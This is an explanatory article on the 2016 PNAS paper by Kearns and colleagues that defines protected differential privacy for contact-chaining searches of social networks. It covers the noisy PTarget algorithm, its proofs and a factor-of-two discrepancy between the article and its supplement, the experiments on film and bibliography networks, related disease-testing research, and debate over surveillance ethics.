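# Searching a Social Network for Targets While Protecting Bystanders: The 2016 Paper by Kearns, Roth, Wu and Yaroslavtsev

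## The problem and the privacy guarantee

*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* is a computer science paper on how to search a network of human contacts for a few wanted people, such as terrorists or carriers of a disease, while limiting what the search reveals about everyone else. Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Grigory Yaroslavtsev, all then at the University of Pennsylvania, published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in January 2016. They had posted a preprint in June 2015 under the title *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*. They propose a new definition of privacy, present a noisy search algorithm that satisfies it, and test the algorithm on two large networks.

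Kearns and his co-authors assume that an agency, such as an intelligence service or a health authority, already holds the whole contact network. They ask what outsiders could work out from the agency's visible actions, such as arresting someone, ordering a quarantine or publishing a most-wanted list. Most arguments about surveillance instead concern who may collect or look at personal data.

### A study of bulk surveillance

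The project grew out of a government inquiry. In mid-2013 Edward Snowden disclosed internal documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including evidence that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. In a January 2014 directive, the president asked whether software could let the intelligence agencies gather information about chosen targets instead. The National Research Council, an advisory body of the US national academies, took up the question, and Kearns served on the nine-member committee that studied it for five months.

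The National Research Council committee concluded in *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) that no software technique fully substitutes for bulk collection when analysts need information about the past after a new target comes to light. If a man becomes a suspect today, analysts can look up his calls from last year only if somebody had already stored them.

Kearns and colleagues cite this finding in their introduction and take it to mean that bulk data "are essential in current counterterrorism practices". That is stronger than what the National Research Council committee wrote. The committee had no mandate to weigh lost intelligence against gained privacy, and it added that the lack of a full replacement for bulk collection does not mean the practice must continue. It also concluded that automatic controls on the use of stored data could help to protect privacy. The PNAS paper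 is closest to this last idea, since it leaves the data in place and restricts how the agency uses them.

While the paper was in preparation, the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 stopped the bulk collection of domestic call records and let the intelligence agencies obtain them only in strictly limited ways, as Landau and Lubin (2020) recount in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value*. The agencies could still search the records by contact chaining, the technique that the paper sets out to make safer for bystanders. According to the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the NSA received more than 151 million call records in 2016 and 434 million in 2018, and used them for contact chaining.

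### Contact chaining and the innocent go-between

Contact chaining means searching outward from a known target, first to the people who have communicated with the target (one hop), then to the people who have communicated with them (two hops), and so on. The National Research Council committee illustrated it with a hypothetical hunt for Somali pirates. An analyst displays every call to or from a known pirate, A, over the past 18 days, then does the same for B, who talks to A often. Three people have been in touch with both. One of them, C, also talks to other known pirates and may be a "missing link" between two networks. Many of the other contacts a chain turns up, such as a car mechanic or an IT help desk, are of no interest.

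In that story, the person in the middle is a valuable find, but the difficulty comes when that person has done nothing wrong. Penn Today, the university's news site, gave an example in its report on the research. Alice is a doctor who specialises in a rare disease. Her patient Betty lives in the same small town and is related to another doctor, Charles. Investigators who suspect Charles's practice of insurance fraud follow his contacts to Betty and hers to Alice, and discover that Alice's practice may be committing the same kind of fraud. They arrest Alice and Charles.

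Nobody has published anything about Betty. But people in town know that she is related to Charles, and she is the only link between the two practices. Anyone who wonders how the investigators got from one practice to the other will infer that they went through Betty, and will then wonder why she was in touch with a specialist in a rare disease.

The investigators in this story acted only against the people they were looking for, and no file leaked. Access controls and audit logs would not have protected Betty, because the choice of whom to arrest depended on her contacts and so revealed information about her. To infer that information, an observer must know that investigators follow contacts and that no one else connected the two doctors, which people in a small town could plausibly know.

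Now suppose that fifty people had innocent ties to both practices. The town would learn almost nothing about Betty from the same two arrests, since any of the other forty-nine could have been the route. Kearns told Penn Today that in such a case it would be acceptable to arrest both doctors, because "each bridge has plausible deniability". If Betty is the only bridge, deleting her contacts would prevent Alice's arrest, so the arrest is evidence about Betty. With fifty bridges, deleting her contacts would make almost no difference to whether Alice is arrested. Where real bridges are scarce, a randomized search can create deniability, because it might have reached Alice without Betty.

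### The model

Kearns and colleagues represent the population as a graph. Each person is a vertex, and an edge joins two people who have been in contact by phone, in person or through a payment. A person's private data are the edges that touch their vertex, which together give the full list of their contacts.

Every person also has a *status bit*, which is fixed and hidden and places him or her in one of two groups. The *targeted* are the people the agency wants to find, and they get no privacy guarantee. The *protected* are everyone else. The agency can learn a person's status bit only by investigating that person, through surveillance, a background check or a medical test. The model assumes that these investigations are secret and always correct. A person's status does not depend on his or her contacts, so Betty would still be protected if all her edges changed.

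Investigations are costly, so the agency has an *investigation budget*, a limit on the number of people whose status bits it can examine. The authors aim for a budget roughly the size of the targeted group, which may be far smaller than the protected group. The problem arises from this limit, because an agency that could investigate everybody would not need the network, and its results would reveal nothing about anyone's contacts. With a small budget, the agency has to use people's contacts to decide whom to investigate, so its results depend on those contacts.

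The search starts from at least one target the agency already knows and produces an ordered list of confirmed targets. People the agency investigates and clears never appear on it. The order is part of the output because outsiders may be able to see it, as when Charles was arrested before Alice. The analysis is the same whether the agency arrests the people on the list or gives them medical treatment. These actions follow from the list, so limiting what the list reveals also limits what the actions reveal.

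### Ordinary differential privacy

The paper's guarantee is a variant of *differential privacy*, a standard that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. For example, someone who knows a firm's average salary before and after a new employee joins can calculate what the newcomer earns. If the firm adds a little random noise to each published average, the averages stay useful but no longer reveal the newcomer's salary.

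For networks, the definition starts from pairs of networks that differ in one person's data. Two networks G and G′ are *neighbouring* if one can turn G into G′ by rewiring the edges of a single vertex in any way whatever, including deleting them all. (The word describes a relation between two whole networks here, not between two people in one of them.) A randomised algorithm A then satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring networks and every set S of possible outputs,

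Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own random choices. The number ε measures the privacy loss, and Kearns and colleagues call e^ε the *risk multiplier* because one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most that amount. At ε = 0 the multiplier is 1, and the person's contacts have no effect. At ε = 0.1 it is about 1.105, so an event that would have had a 1% chance without someone's true contacts has at most a 1.105% chance with them. At ε = 0.69 the chance can double. The inequality holds for every person and every event, including events the agency never thought of, such as a neighbour's guess about an illness. It also holds in both directions, because either network can be G.

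Researchers call this version *vertex* differential privacy. A weaker alternative, *edge* differential privacy, compares networks that differ in one link. It would hide whether Betty ever called Alice, but it gives much less protection to a pattern of many links, such as regular contact with the members of a religious group. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Data Privacy Beyond Differential Privacy* (2017), describes the vertex version as the strongest in use for networks.

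The guarantee is strong, but it covers only what a person's own data contribute. Wu gives the example of Bobby, a smoker whose insurer raises his premium after a medical study links smoking to lung cancer. Bobby is worse off, but the study would have found the same link without him, so differential privacy does not count this as a breach. This limit matters more in a social network, because people's contacts resemble those of their friends and families. *Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2013) notes that when data are correlated, a differentially private algorithm may fail to stop an attacker from learning sensitive facts. If Betty's husband also phones Alice's clinic, his calls are evidence about Betty, and the guarantee for her own contacts does not cover them.

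Ordinary differential privacy is too strong for a search that has to name people. Suppose the agency could find a certain target only through his contacts. If he had no contacts in the network, a search on a limited budget would have no clue leading to him. Suppose it would then name him by luck once in a thousand runs. The inequality caps the chance of naming him in the real network at e^ε in a thousand. To find him nine times out of ten, the agency would need a risk multiplier, e^ε, of at least 900, which means an ε of about 6.8. The definition gives everybody the same ε, so Betty's risk multiplier would also be at least 900, which would hardly protect her.

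### Protected differential privacy

The remedy that Kearns and colleagues propose is to keep the inequality and change which networks count as neighbouring. Under *protected differential privacy*, G and G′ are neighbouring only if two conditions hold:

- both networks divide the population into the same targeted and protected groups;
- one can turn G into G′ by rewiring the edges of a single *protected* person.

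An algorithm satisfies ε-protected differential privacy if the inequality above holds for all such pairs. No such pair differs in a link between two targets, so the definition does not limit how much the output can depend on those links.

Suppose a search with no randomness finds Alice if Betty's contacts are in the network and misses her otherwise. The probability of finding Alice is then 1 in one network and 0 in its neighbour. No finite ε satisfies 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, so plain contact chaining of this kind fails the definition. With an algorithm that meets it at ε = 0.1, Alice's arrest, and anything the town concludes from it, would be at most 1.105 times as likely as if Betty had never been in touch with her.

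The guarantee covers every link that a protected person has, including links to targets. Betty needs this protection because both of her revealing ties are to targets. Kearns et al. write, a little loosely, that they offer no guarantee about the edges "incident to targeted individuals", which, read literally, would leave those ties unprotected. The formal definition is stricter. Rewiring a protected person's edges can add or remove links to anyone, so only links between two targets are unprotected.

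The definition also cannot hide anyone's status, because the purpose of the search is to publish the status of the people it finds. It does not hide a person's existence either. The authors have in mind a government that already has an index of its citizens from birth and immigration records and wants to protect their dealings with one another.

Wu's thesis states the definition in a second way, by dividing the edges into links between targets and all other edges. A search algorithm satisfies protected differential privacy if it is differentially private in the ordinary sense with respect to the second group, whatever it does with the first. The agency could never make this division itself, since it does not know who the targets are until it has investigated them. The purpose of the division is to let proofs use the standard tools of differential privacy.

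### Blowfish and personal privacy levels

The Blowfish framework of He and colleagues had already provided a general way to redefine the neighbouring relation. Whoever publishes the data writes a policy stating which facts about individuals must stay secret and what the public already knows, and this policy determines which pairs of databases the inequality has to cover. He and colleagues briefly mention a "privacy agnostic" person, for whom the policy lists no secrets, but they study only policies that treat everyone alike. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition fits within Blowfish and say that nobody had expressed it there before.

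A target's contacts with protected people stay covered to protect those people, because a contact belongs to two people, whereas each row in an ordinary table belongs to one. Declaring every target privacy agnostic therefore does not quite match the guarantee.

Some general results apply to this guarantee because it belongs to the Blowfish family. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) restates one of them: if it takes several permitted changes to get from one dataset to another, the privacy loss is ε times the number of changes. If Betty, her husband and her sister are all protected, and their contacts together reveal her illness, the risk multiplier for the three of them jointly is e^(3ε), or about 1.35 at ε = 0.1.

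Another line of work gives each person, or each item of data, its own ε. In *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Alaggan, Gambs and Kermarrec, 2015), every item has a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies ε. A weight of 1 gives the standard guarantee, and 0 gives absolute privacy. Users can ask for more protection than the standard but not less, so nobody is left unprotected. Kearns and colleagues dismiss such schemes as incompatible with identifying targets, and the 900-fold multiplier supports their view for any modest ε.

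The dismissal is less convincing if ε may be infinite. If every target has an infinite ε and every protected person has the same finite one, the remaining inequalities are those of protected differential privacy. The two approaches differ in who knows the privacy levels. Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2017) point out in *One-sided Differential Privacy* that personalised schemes assume everyone's level is public, while in the search problem the agency is trying to discover it.

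Doudalis and his co-authors also show how infinite levels can backfire. Suppose a building's tracking system reports people's locations freely except in the smokers' lounge, the only place it treats as sensitive. When the system returns no location for Bob, everybody knows he is in the lounge. The attack works because the sensitivity of Bob's record depends on what the record contains. Kearns and his co-authors avoid it by assuming in their model that a person's status is fixed independently of his or her contacts, so an observer who learns that Betty is protected learns nothing about whom she calls.

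## How the private search works and why it protects bystanders

Kearns and colleagues describe two search algorithms. *Target* is ordinary contact chaining with no privacy protection. *PTarget* runs the same search but adds random noise at one step.

Both algorithms find targets one *targeted component* at a time, meaning a group of targets who are linked directly or through other targets. If Charles is in touch with a colleague who is also committing fraud, the two belong to the same component. Alice belongs to a different one, because her only connection to them runs through Betty, who is protected. The search finds everyone in the current component, then looks for a first member of the next, and repeats.

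### Phase one: finding the rest of a component

The search starts from a known target and queues that person's direct contacts. It examines the status bit of each person in the queue, starting with those who have the most direct links to the targets found so far. When it finds a new target, it adds that person to the output list and their contacts to the queue. The phase ends when the search has examined every contact of every target it has found. By then it has found the whole component, because if any members were missing, at least one would be in direct contact with a listed target and would already have been examined.

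PTarget uses no noise here. Betty is a direct contact of Charles, so the agency will certainly investigate her. The algorithm limits only what the list of confirmed targets reveals about her.

### Phase two: looking for the next component

At this point no unexamined person has a direct link to a known target, so the search must rely on indirect connections. It uses a *statistic of proximity*, a function f(G, v, S) that scores how close person v is, in network G, to the set S of targets found so far. The Target algorithm scores everyone it has not yet examined, then examines them from the highest score down until it finds a target. That person becomes the starting point for another round of phase one.

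PTarget adds an independent random number to each score before sorting the scores. It draws these numbers from the Laplace distribution Lap(b), whose density at x is (1/2b)·exp(−|x|/b). The density peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides, and b is the average absolute value of a draw. Under Lap(20), half of all draws lie between about −14 and 14.

The right amount of noise depends on how far one protected person can move the scores. Kearns and his co-authors define the *targeted sensitivity* of a statistic as

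Δ(f) = max |f(G, t, S) − f(G′, t, S)|,

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring networks G and G′, all targets t and all sets S of known targets. Only the scores of targets count, because protected people never appear in the output. This restriction keeps the noise small. Suppose the score is the number of people who know both v and a known target. If Betty had no contacts and then acquired 300, all of whom knew Charles, her own score would jump from 0 to 300. But she could raise anyone else's score by only one.

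The paper's supplement gives four statistics. In the table, d is the largest number of contacts anyone in the network has, and ℓ is a limit on path length.

| Statistic | What it measures for person v | Bound on targeted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | The maximum flow between v and the known targets along paths of at most ℓ links | d |
| Paths | The number of paths of at most ℓ links from v to known targets | (ℓ−1)d^(ℓ−1) |
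| Triangles | The number of pairs of known targets who form a triangle with v | d |
| Common neighbours | The number of people in touch with both v and at least one known target | 1 |

The bound for paths is large because one person can sit at any of ℓ−1 positions along a path, with up to d^(ℓ−1) paths running through each position. With 100 contacts per person and paths of three links, the bound is 20,000. Noise on that scale would hide most differences between people. The experiments use the common-neighbours statistic, which counts each go-between once, however many known targets that person knows.

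The triangle statistic is useless in phase two. Phase one has already examined everyone with a direct link to a known target, so everyone left scores zero. The statistic does have a true sensitivity of zero rather than d, because all three corners of the triangle would be targets and a protected person therefore cannot affect a target's score.

### An example with four targets

Suppose A and B are targets who phone each other. B also has four protected contacts. Two of them, Betty and Dan, know a third target, C, and the other two know a fourth target, E. The search starts from A, finds B, and clears B's four protected contacts. It then has to choose between C and E, who each share two contacts with B, and it breaks ties in favor of C.

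Target therefore produces a list that begins A, B, C. If Betty had never been in touch with C, C's score would be 1 and the list would begin A, B, E. Someone who knew every other link in the network could tell from the order of the arrests whether Betty had been in touch with C.

PTarget, with Lap(20) noise, makes the order nearly uninformative. When C's score is g points behind E's, the chance that C still comes out ahead is

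½ · e^(−g/b) · (1 + g/2b).

With Betty's link, g is 0 and the chance is 0.500. Without it, g is 1 and the chance is about 0.488. The ratio is about 1.03, so C is only slightly more likely to be arrested before E if Betty knew C than if she did not.

The noise also makes the search less efficient. Suppose 200,000 unexamined people have a score of zero. By the formula above, on average about 95,000 of them would rank ahead of a target who scores 2 once noise is added. About 2,400 would rank ahead of a target who scores 100, and only 27 ahead of one who scores 200. PTarget is therefore practical only if the remaining targets score far above most other people. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that any theorem about its usefulness would have to assume such a margin, and they rely on experiments instead.

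### Why the guarantee holds

The paper's main theorem is that PTarget satisfies (k−1)ε-protected differential privacy when it finds k targeted components. The proof compares the search's output on two neighbouring networks, which differ only in the contacts of one protected person, say Betty.

**Phase one causes no privacy loss because its output is the same for both networks.** The two networks contain the same targets and the same links between targets. The search may examine Betty in only one of them, but this does not change which targets it finds or their order, because each target's place in the queue relative to other targets depends only on that target's links to targets already found.

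This argument depends on ranking people by direct links. In the main article, phase one uses the chosen proximity statistic, which could be common neighbours. In that case Betty's contacts could determine which of two targets in the same component comes first, and the order of the list would reveal something about her. The supplement's algorithm avoids this by always counting direct links in phase one.

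**In phase two, the next name on the list is the remaining target with the highest noisy score**, because the search never lists the protected people it clears. Researchers call this procedure *report noisy max*. The agency could not run it on the targets alone, since it does not know who they are, but the result is the same as if it had.

*Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017), a thesis on proof methods for randomised programs, contains a short proof that this procedure is private. Adapted to the search, it runs as follows:

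1. Suppose C has the highest noisy score in network G, given some particular set of random draws.
2. Move to network G′. Keep every other target's draw the same, and increase C's draw by 2Δ.
3. C's true score may be up to Δ lower in G′, so its noisy score is at least Δ higher than before. No rival's score has risen by more than Δ, so C still wins.
4. Under Lap(b), moving one draw by 2Δ changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/b). The chance that C wins in G is therefore at most e^(2Δ/b) times the chance that C wins in G′.

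If b = 2Δ/ε, the factor is e^ε, regardless of how many targets are left. A cruder proof would add ε to the privacy loss for every score, so the total would grow with the number of targets being compared.

The privacy losses of successive private steps can be added together, a standard result called *composition*. Finding k components takes k−1 rounds of phase two, because the first component comes from the target the agency already knew, so the total privacy loss is (k−1)ε. Finding a component of 500 targets adds no more to this total than finding a component of one, so the guarantee is strongest when the targets belong to a few large components.

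The supplement also gives an alternative bound for long searches. It allows a small probability δ on top of the usual limit: the chance of an event in one network may be up to e^ε times its chance in the other, plus δ. In return, the total privacy loss is

2√(2(k−1) ln(1/δ)) · ε.

This is smaller than (k−1)ε only when k−1 is greater than 8 ln(1/δ), which is about 110 for δ = 10⁻⁶. With 400 rounds, the alternative bound is about 210ε instead of 400ε. With ten rounds, it is about 33ε, more than three times the bound from simple addition.

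### A missing factor of two

The article and its supplement give different amounts of noise for PTarget. In the article, PTarget draws noise from Lap(Δ/ε), and each new component adds ε to the privacy loss. But that amount of noise gives a loss of 2ε by the supplement's own lemma on report noisy max and by the proof above. The algorithm in the supplement uses four times the noise, Lap(4Δ/ε), and allots ε/2 to ranking people and ε/2 to deciding when to stop. Wu's thesis repeats both formulas. The evidence for this conflict is a calculation with the published lemmas, not a published correction.

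The factor of two is there because rewiring one person can raise one target's score while lowering another's. Suppose Betty had known E instead of C. C's score would fall from 2 to 1 and E's would rise from 2 to 3, changing the gap by two points. The chance that C comes first would drop from 0.500 to about 0.475, a ratio of 1.0525. With Lap(20) noise and a sensitivity of 1, the article's formula gives ε = 0.05 and limits the risk multiplier to 1.0513, which even this small example slightly exceeds. The ratio grows with E's initial lead, reaching about 1.09 at 100 points and approaching e^0.1, or 1.105, as the lead increases further.

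The article's formula would be right if all the scores moved in the same direction. *Free Gap Estimates from the Exponential Mechanism, Sparse Vector, Noisy Max* (2020) calls this property *monotonicity* and notes that it can let an algorithm use less noise. *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof that, under this condition, report noisy max with Lap(1/ε) noise is ε-differentially private for scores of sensitivity 1.

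Part of the article's claim still holds, because if Betty loses all her contacts, other people's common-neighbour scores can only fall or stay the same. Her privacy loss is therefore at most ε per component compared with a world in which she had no contacts. But protected differential privacy also covers worlds in which she had different contacts, and there the limit is 2ε. The risk multipliers reported for the experiments use the lower figure.

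### When to stop

If no targets remain, phase two continues until it has examined the whole population. Stopping after K unsuccessful investigations would prevent this, but a fixed cut-off can leak information. Suppose K is 1,000 and the next target is 1,000th in the noisy ranking. If Betty knew one more person, that person might overtake the target and push him to 1,001st, and the search would end without naming him. The proof for phase two does not account for how many protected people come before a target, but with a cut-off this number affects the output.

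The supplement solves this by randomising K as well. The algorithm adds noise drawn from Lap(2·IC(f)/ε) to K, where IC(f) is the statistic's *impact cardinality*, the largest number of people whose scores can change when one protected person's contacts change.

Impact cardinality can be large even when sensitivity is small. If Betty has 500 contacts and one of them is a known target, she adds one point to the common-neighbour score of each of the others, so the impact cardinality is at least about 500. At ε = 0.1, the noise on K would have a scale of 10,000. If the agency had set K at 1,000, the randomised limit would be negative about 45% of the time, and the search would stop before investigating anybody. The supplement says a good statistic should have a small impact cardinality, but gives no bounds on it for any of its four examples.

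The proof for this stopping rule also has a gap. It relies on a version of report noisy max that releases both the winner and its noisy score, and the supplement puts the privacy loss of this step at 2ε. But *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* reports that researchers had found subtle errors in the privacy proof for that version, and that no correct proof was known. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) tested a closely related procedure that returns only the highest noisy score, and found counterexamples to its claimed guarantee. The highest noisy score is low only if every noisy score is low. If one person's data raise all the scores at once, each is less likely to be low, and these effects multiply, so the privacy loss can grow with the number of scores. PTarget never publishes the winning score, so the gap in the proof does not show that the algorithm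 leaks private information.

Wu's thesis replaces the stopping rule with one that avoids this step. The revised algorithm first picks a threshold score that roughly K unexamined people exceed. It then adds a fake target with that score to the ranking and stops if it reaches the fake before a real one. To choose the threshold, it uses the *exponential mechanism*, which selects an option at random and gives better options exponentially higher chances (Li, Purcell and colleagues, *Private Graph Data Release*, 2021). The mechanism's precision still depends on impact cardinality, so well-connected people remain a problem.

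Neither version limits phase one, which has to run until it has examined every contact of every target found. A strict cap on the total number of investigations would break the guarantee. Suppose the agency can investigate only 100 people, and B is the last of A's 100 contacts in the queue. The search finds B, but if Betty were also in touch with A and came earlier in the queue, B would be 101st and the search would miss him. No noise protects Betty, so anyone who saw B on the list would know for certain that she was not among A's contacts.

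## What the experiments showed

Kearns and colleagues measured how much the noise in PTarget slows its search by running PTarget and Target on the same networks and counting how many targets each had found after a given number of investigations.

### Actors, authors and simulated targets

The experiments used two public datasets. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, supplied a network of 956,043 authors, with 3,738,044 links between coauthors. The Internet Movie Database (IMDB) supplied 235,710 film actors, with 4,587,715 links between people who had appeared in the same film. Kearns and his colleagues removed the links between people who had worked together only once, so that the targets would split into separate groups more easily. They do not say whether they counted the links before or after this step. The article presents results only for IMDB and describes those for DBLP as "quite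 similar".

Neither dataset contains a group of wanted people. The authors could have chosen a natural group, such as everyone who writes on one research topic, but they wanted to control how the targets clustered. They therefore created targets by simulating an infection:

1. The infection starts with one person and spreads for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, every healthy contact of the infected group catches it with probability p.
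2. Each infected person then becomes immune with probability q. Those who remain infected are the targets, and everyone else is protected.

The second step breaks the targets into separate components that lie close together. Suppose the infection passes from Ann to Ben to Cara, and Ben then becomes immune. If Ann and Cara have no other connection through targets, they are now in different components, with Ben between them as a protected person. Ben is in the same position as Betty in the earlier example.

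### Three patterns of targets

PTarget ranked people by common neighbours and added Lap(20) noise to the scores. The researchers ran it 200 times on each set of targets because its results vary with the random draws. Target is deterministic, so it needed only one run. PTarget's performance depended mainly on the sizes of the targeted components.

When one component was much larger than the rest, PTarget performed nearly as well as Target. The two algorithms behave identically inside a component, so PTarget could fall behind only while looking for the large one. If a search starts inside the large component and spends its whole budget there, both algorithms find the same people. In the plotted example, both searches found a few small components before reaching the large one, and PTarget's risk multiplier levelled off at about 1.17.

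PTarget lagged further behind Target when the targets formed several fairly large components. In that case, both algorithms used more of their budgets in phase two, the only phase with noise, and found fewer targets. Some individual runs of PTarget still beat Target, because the noise happened to lead them to a component sooner.

When all the components were small, both algorithms did badly and used most of their budgets investigating protected people. Target found only a few more targets than PTarget, but that small gap is weak evidence in PTarget's favour because Target found so few.

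According to the article's introduction, the private algorithms find "almost as many" targets as the non-private ones. This is fair when there is one dominant component, but generous when there are several large ones. The article gives no figure for the gap in any of the three cases.

### What the risk multipliers mean

The risk multiplier stayed below 2 in all three cases. It is calculated from the number of components found, and the experiments did not test what an observer could infer about anyone. By the article's formula, each new component adds 0.05 to the privacy loss, so a multiplier of 1.17 corresponds to about three new components and one just under 2 to about thirteen.

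The supplement's lemma, which doubles the privacy loss for the same noise, gives higher figures:

| New components found | Risk multiplier by the article's formula | Risk multiplier by the supplement's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 13 | 1.92 | 3.67 |

The supplement's stopping rule would raise the multipliers again. By the supplement's accounting, a search with that rule and Lap(20) noise has a privacy loss of 0.2 per component, which gives multipliers of about 1.8 for three components and 13.5 for thirteen. All these figures are upper limits, and the effect on most people would be much smaller.

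The theorem also assumes that the number of components is fixed in advance, but the experiments counted components as the search found them. A search that found three components might have found ten with different random draws, or if Betty had had different contacts. An agency therefore cannot promise Betty a multiplier of 1.35 just because its search found three components. If it set a limit of thirteen new components beforehand, it could promise a multiplier of 3.67, however few the search found.

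The paper's curves show what a search has found after each number of investigations, but an agency could not stop at a chosen number, because a strict cap on investigations breaks the privacy guarantee.

### Would it work on other networks?

The simulated targets suit the algorithm. Ann and Cara end up in different components because someone they both know became immune, and the search ranks people by how many such contacts they share with known targets. Film casts probably help too, because actors who appear together in several films are likely to share many other co-stars, which raises their scores. Phone calls usually link two people at a time, so two members of a terrorist cell might have few contacts in common. Kearns and colleagues did not test the algorithm on a terrorist network or a disease network.

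The noise is also large compared with most people's scores. A person's common-neighbour score cannot exceed their number of contacts, and the average actor has at most about 39. Suppose a target has 39 contacts, all of whom know a target the agency has already found, and 200,000 other people score zero. About 28,000 of those people would still rank ahead of the target on average, by the formula in the previous section.

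PTarget can succeed despite this because some targets have far more contacts than average, and because phase two only has to find any one of the remaining targets. If many remain, the search will soon reach one even with a poor ranking.

The second reason suggests comparing PTarget with a version whose phase two ignores the network and investigates people in random order, which the article does not do. The random choices would not depend on anyone's contacts, so they would cause no privacy loss. With 1,000 targets left among 200,000 people, this version would find one after about 200 investigations on average, most likely in the largest component. The article compares PTarget only with Target, so its results show how much the noise worsens the search but not how much the noisy scores improve on random choice.

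A real disease network shows how much this could matter. *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing* (Choo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses an HIV network of 302 people and 351 links, drawn from records of sexual contacts in a public dataset. People in it average about 2.3 contacts each, so common-neighbour scores would be tiny. With Lap(20) noise, a target who scores 3 would rank behind about 46% of the people who score zero, compared with 50% by pure chance. Reducing the noise to Lap(1) would cut that to about 6%, but each new component would then add 2 to the privacy loss, a risk multiplier of about 7.4.

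### Later work on disease

Choo and colleagues study nearly the same search problem as the PNAS paper, but without privacy protection. A health service tests people one at a time, mostly choosing among the contacts of those it has already tested, and tries to find infections as early as possible. Their method considers both a person's chance of infection and the chance that testing them will lead to further cases. In simulations on the HIV network, it found nearly all the infected people after testing half the population, while other methods found about 80%.

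This kind of search may soon be used in clinics. Kangaslahti, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Embedded Graph Expansion*, adapt it to a network that the health service discovers only as people refer their contacts for testing. They aim to use it in South Africa, where test kits and staff can be scarce. With a quarter of the population tested, their method detected 15.4% more cases on real HIV networks than the methods they compared it with. Neither paper lists a privacy guarantee among its contributions.

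Research on private methods for disease control has mostly addressed other tasks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers proposed contact-tracing apps that give each user a risk score based on the scores of the people they have met. *Protect Your Score* (Romijnders, Louizos and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker who meets only one other person can work out that person's score from the change in their own score the next day. The paper's algorithm prevents this by adding noise to the combined contribution of each day's contacts, with an ε of 1 for each contact's score.

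They tested it on simulated epidemics among 100,000 people, in which the 10% with the highest scores took a test each day. At the peak, 0.5 people per thousand were infected without the privacy noise and 1.1 with it. Raising daily testing to 15% of the population brought the figure down to 0.6. The noise increased infections much more when tests were unreliable. With a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 3%, it raised the peak from 0.6 to 46.6 per thousand, and the extra tests brought that down to 0.7. As with PTarget, a health service can make up for the noise by examining more people.

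Romijnders and colleagues hide how likely a contact is to be infected and assume that the record of who met whom is already available. PTarget instead hides that record and publishes the names of infected people.

A method that names infected people accurately cannot also hide who is infected. Gonen, Langberg and Sprintson (2025) calculate how severe this conflict is in *On Subset Retrieval and Group Testing Problems with Differential Privacy Constraints*. They consider a medical office that wants to tell administrators roughly who is infected without revealing any one person's status. Suppose 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are infected, and the office must supply a list that misses no more than five of them and includes no more than five healthy pupils. Even with that much error, their theorem implies that at ε = 0 the allowance δ must be at least 0.495. Swapping one infected pupil for a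 healthy one could therefore change the probability of some outcome by almost 50 percentage points. The same limit applies to *group testing*, in which a laboratory tests mixed samples from several people, when the person who collects the samples contaminates some of them to add noise. These results are mathematical, not experimental, but they support the PNAS paper's decision to leave the status of targets unprotected.

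Protecting privacy is much easier when nobody needs to be named. *Differentially Private Modeling of Disease Transmission within Human Contact Networks* (Hod, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives everyone in a network full vertex differential privacy, including the infected. Its method releases only noisy statistics, such as the number of links between age groups. Epidemiologists can then generate artificial networks with similar statistics and simulate an epidemic on them.

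The experiments used a network of 10,000 people modelled on a survey of men who have sex with men. For most settings, the privacy noise did not systematically distort the results. In one set of simulations at ε = 1, the noise accounted for 26% of the variation in the share of people infected, while the random generation of artificial networks accounted for 48%. Choosing an unsuitable statistical model of the network did more harm than the noise did.

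Hod and colleagues also had to generate their test network, because large real contact networks of this kind are not public. They attribute this to the sensitivity of the data, and mention the risk to someone who, like Betty, is the only link between two groups.

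## The ethics of surveillance in the paper, and its critics

### The case for unequal privacy

Kearns and colleagues begin by complaining that debates over privacy often have an "all or nothing" flavour, in which privacy has failed unless everyone is guaranteed it. In their view, this makes sense only if everybody has an equal claim to privacy, and few people would say that terrorists do. They assume that agencies hold the data and need it. They conclude that researchers should acknowledge the trade-off between privacy and safety and design algorithms to manage it.

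The claim that targets deserve less privacy is plausible for terrorists, but the model also covers people with an infectious disease, who have done nothing wrong. The paper mentions "the privacy rights of the infected" when it discusses Ebola. A search that names infected people has to reveal their diagnosis, but the paper's definition goes further and removes all protection from links between two targets. Two people with HIV might want to hide their relationship as much as their illness.

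The authors take no side on whether governments should have the data. According to Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*, Kearns said that giving his opinion of bulk collection "would detract" from the paper's scientific aim. In *Researchers Balance Privacy/Security in Network Analysis*, a University of Pennsylvania news article on the Association of American Universities' website, Roth framed the research question as how to have "as little intrusion as possible while still being able to catch terrorists". PTarget, however, increases intrusion as the paper uses the term.

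### Informational privacy and intrusion

The paper's algorithms protect what Kearns and his coauthors call *informational privacy*, which concerns how much others can deduce about a protected person from the results of a search. They distinguish this from the harm of being investigated at all, even in secret, which they call *intrusion*, a term from the legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy. They acknowledge that their algorithms increase one kind of privacy by reducing the other.

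The formulas from earlier sections show roughly how much protecting bystanders hinders the search. Suppose one target remains, with a common-neighbour score of 100, among 200,000 protected people who all score zero. The multipliers below use the supplement's lemma.

| Noise | Highest risk multiplier for finding this target | Protected people investigated first, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lap(10) | 1.22 | 27 |
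| Lap(20) | 1.11 | 2,400 |
| Lap(40) | 1.05 | 18,500 |

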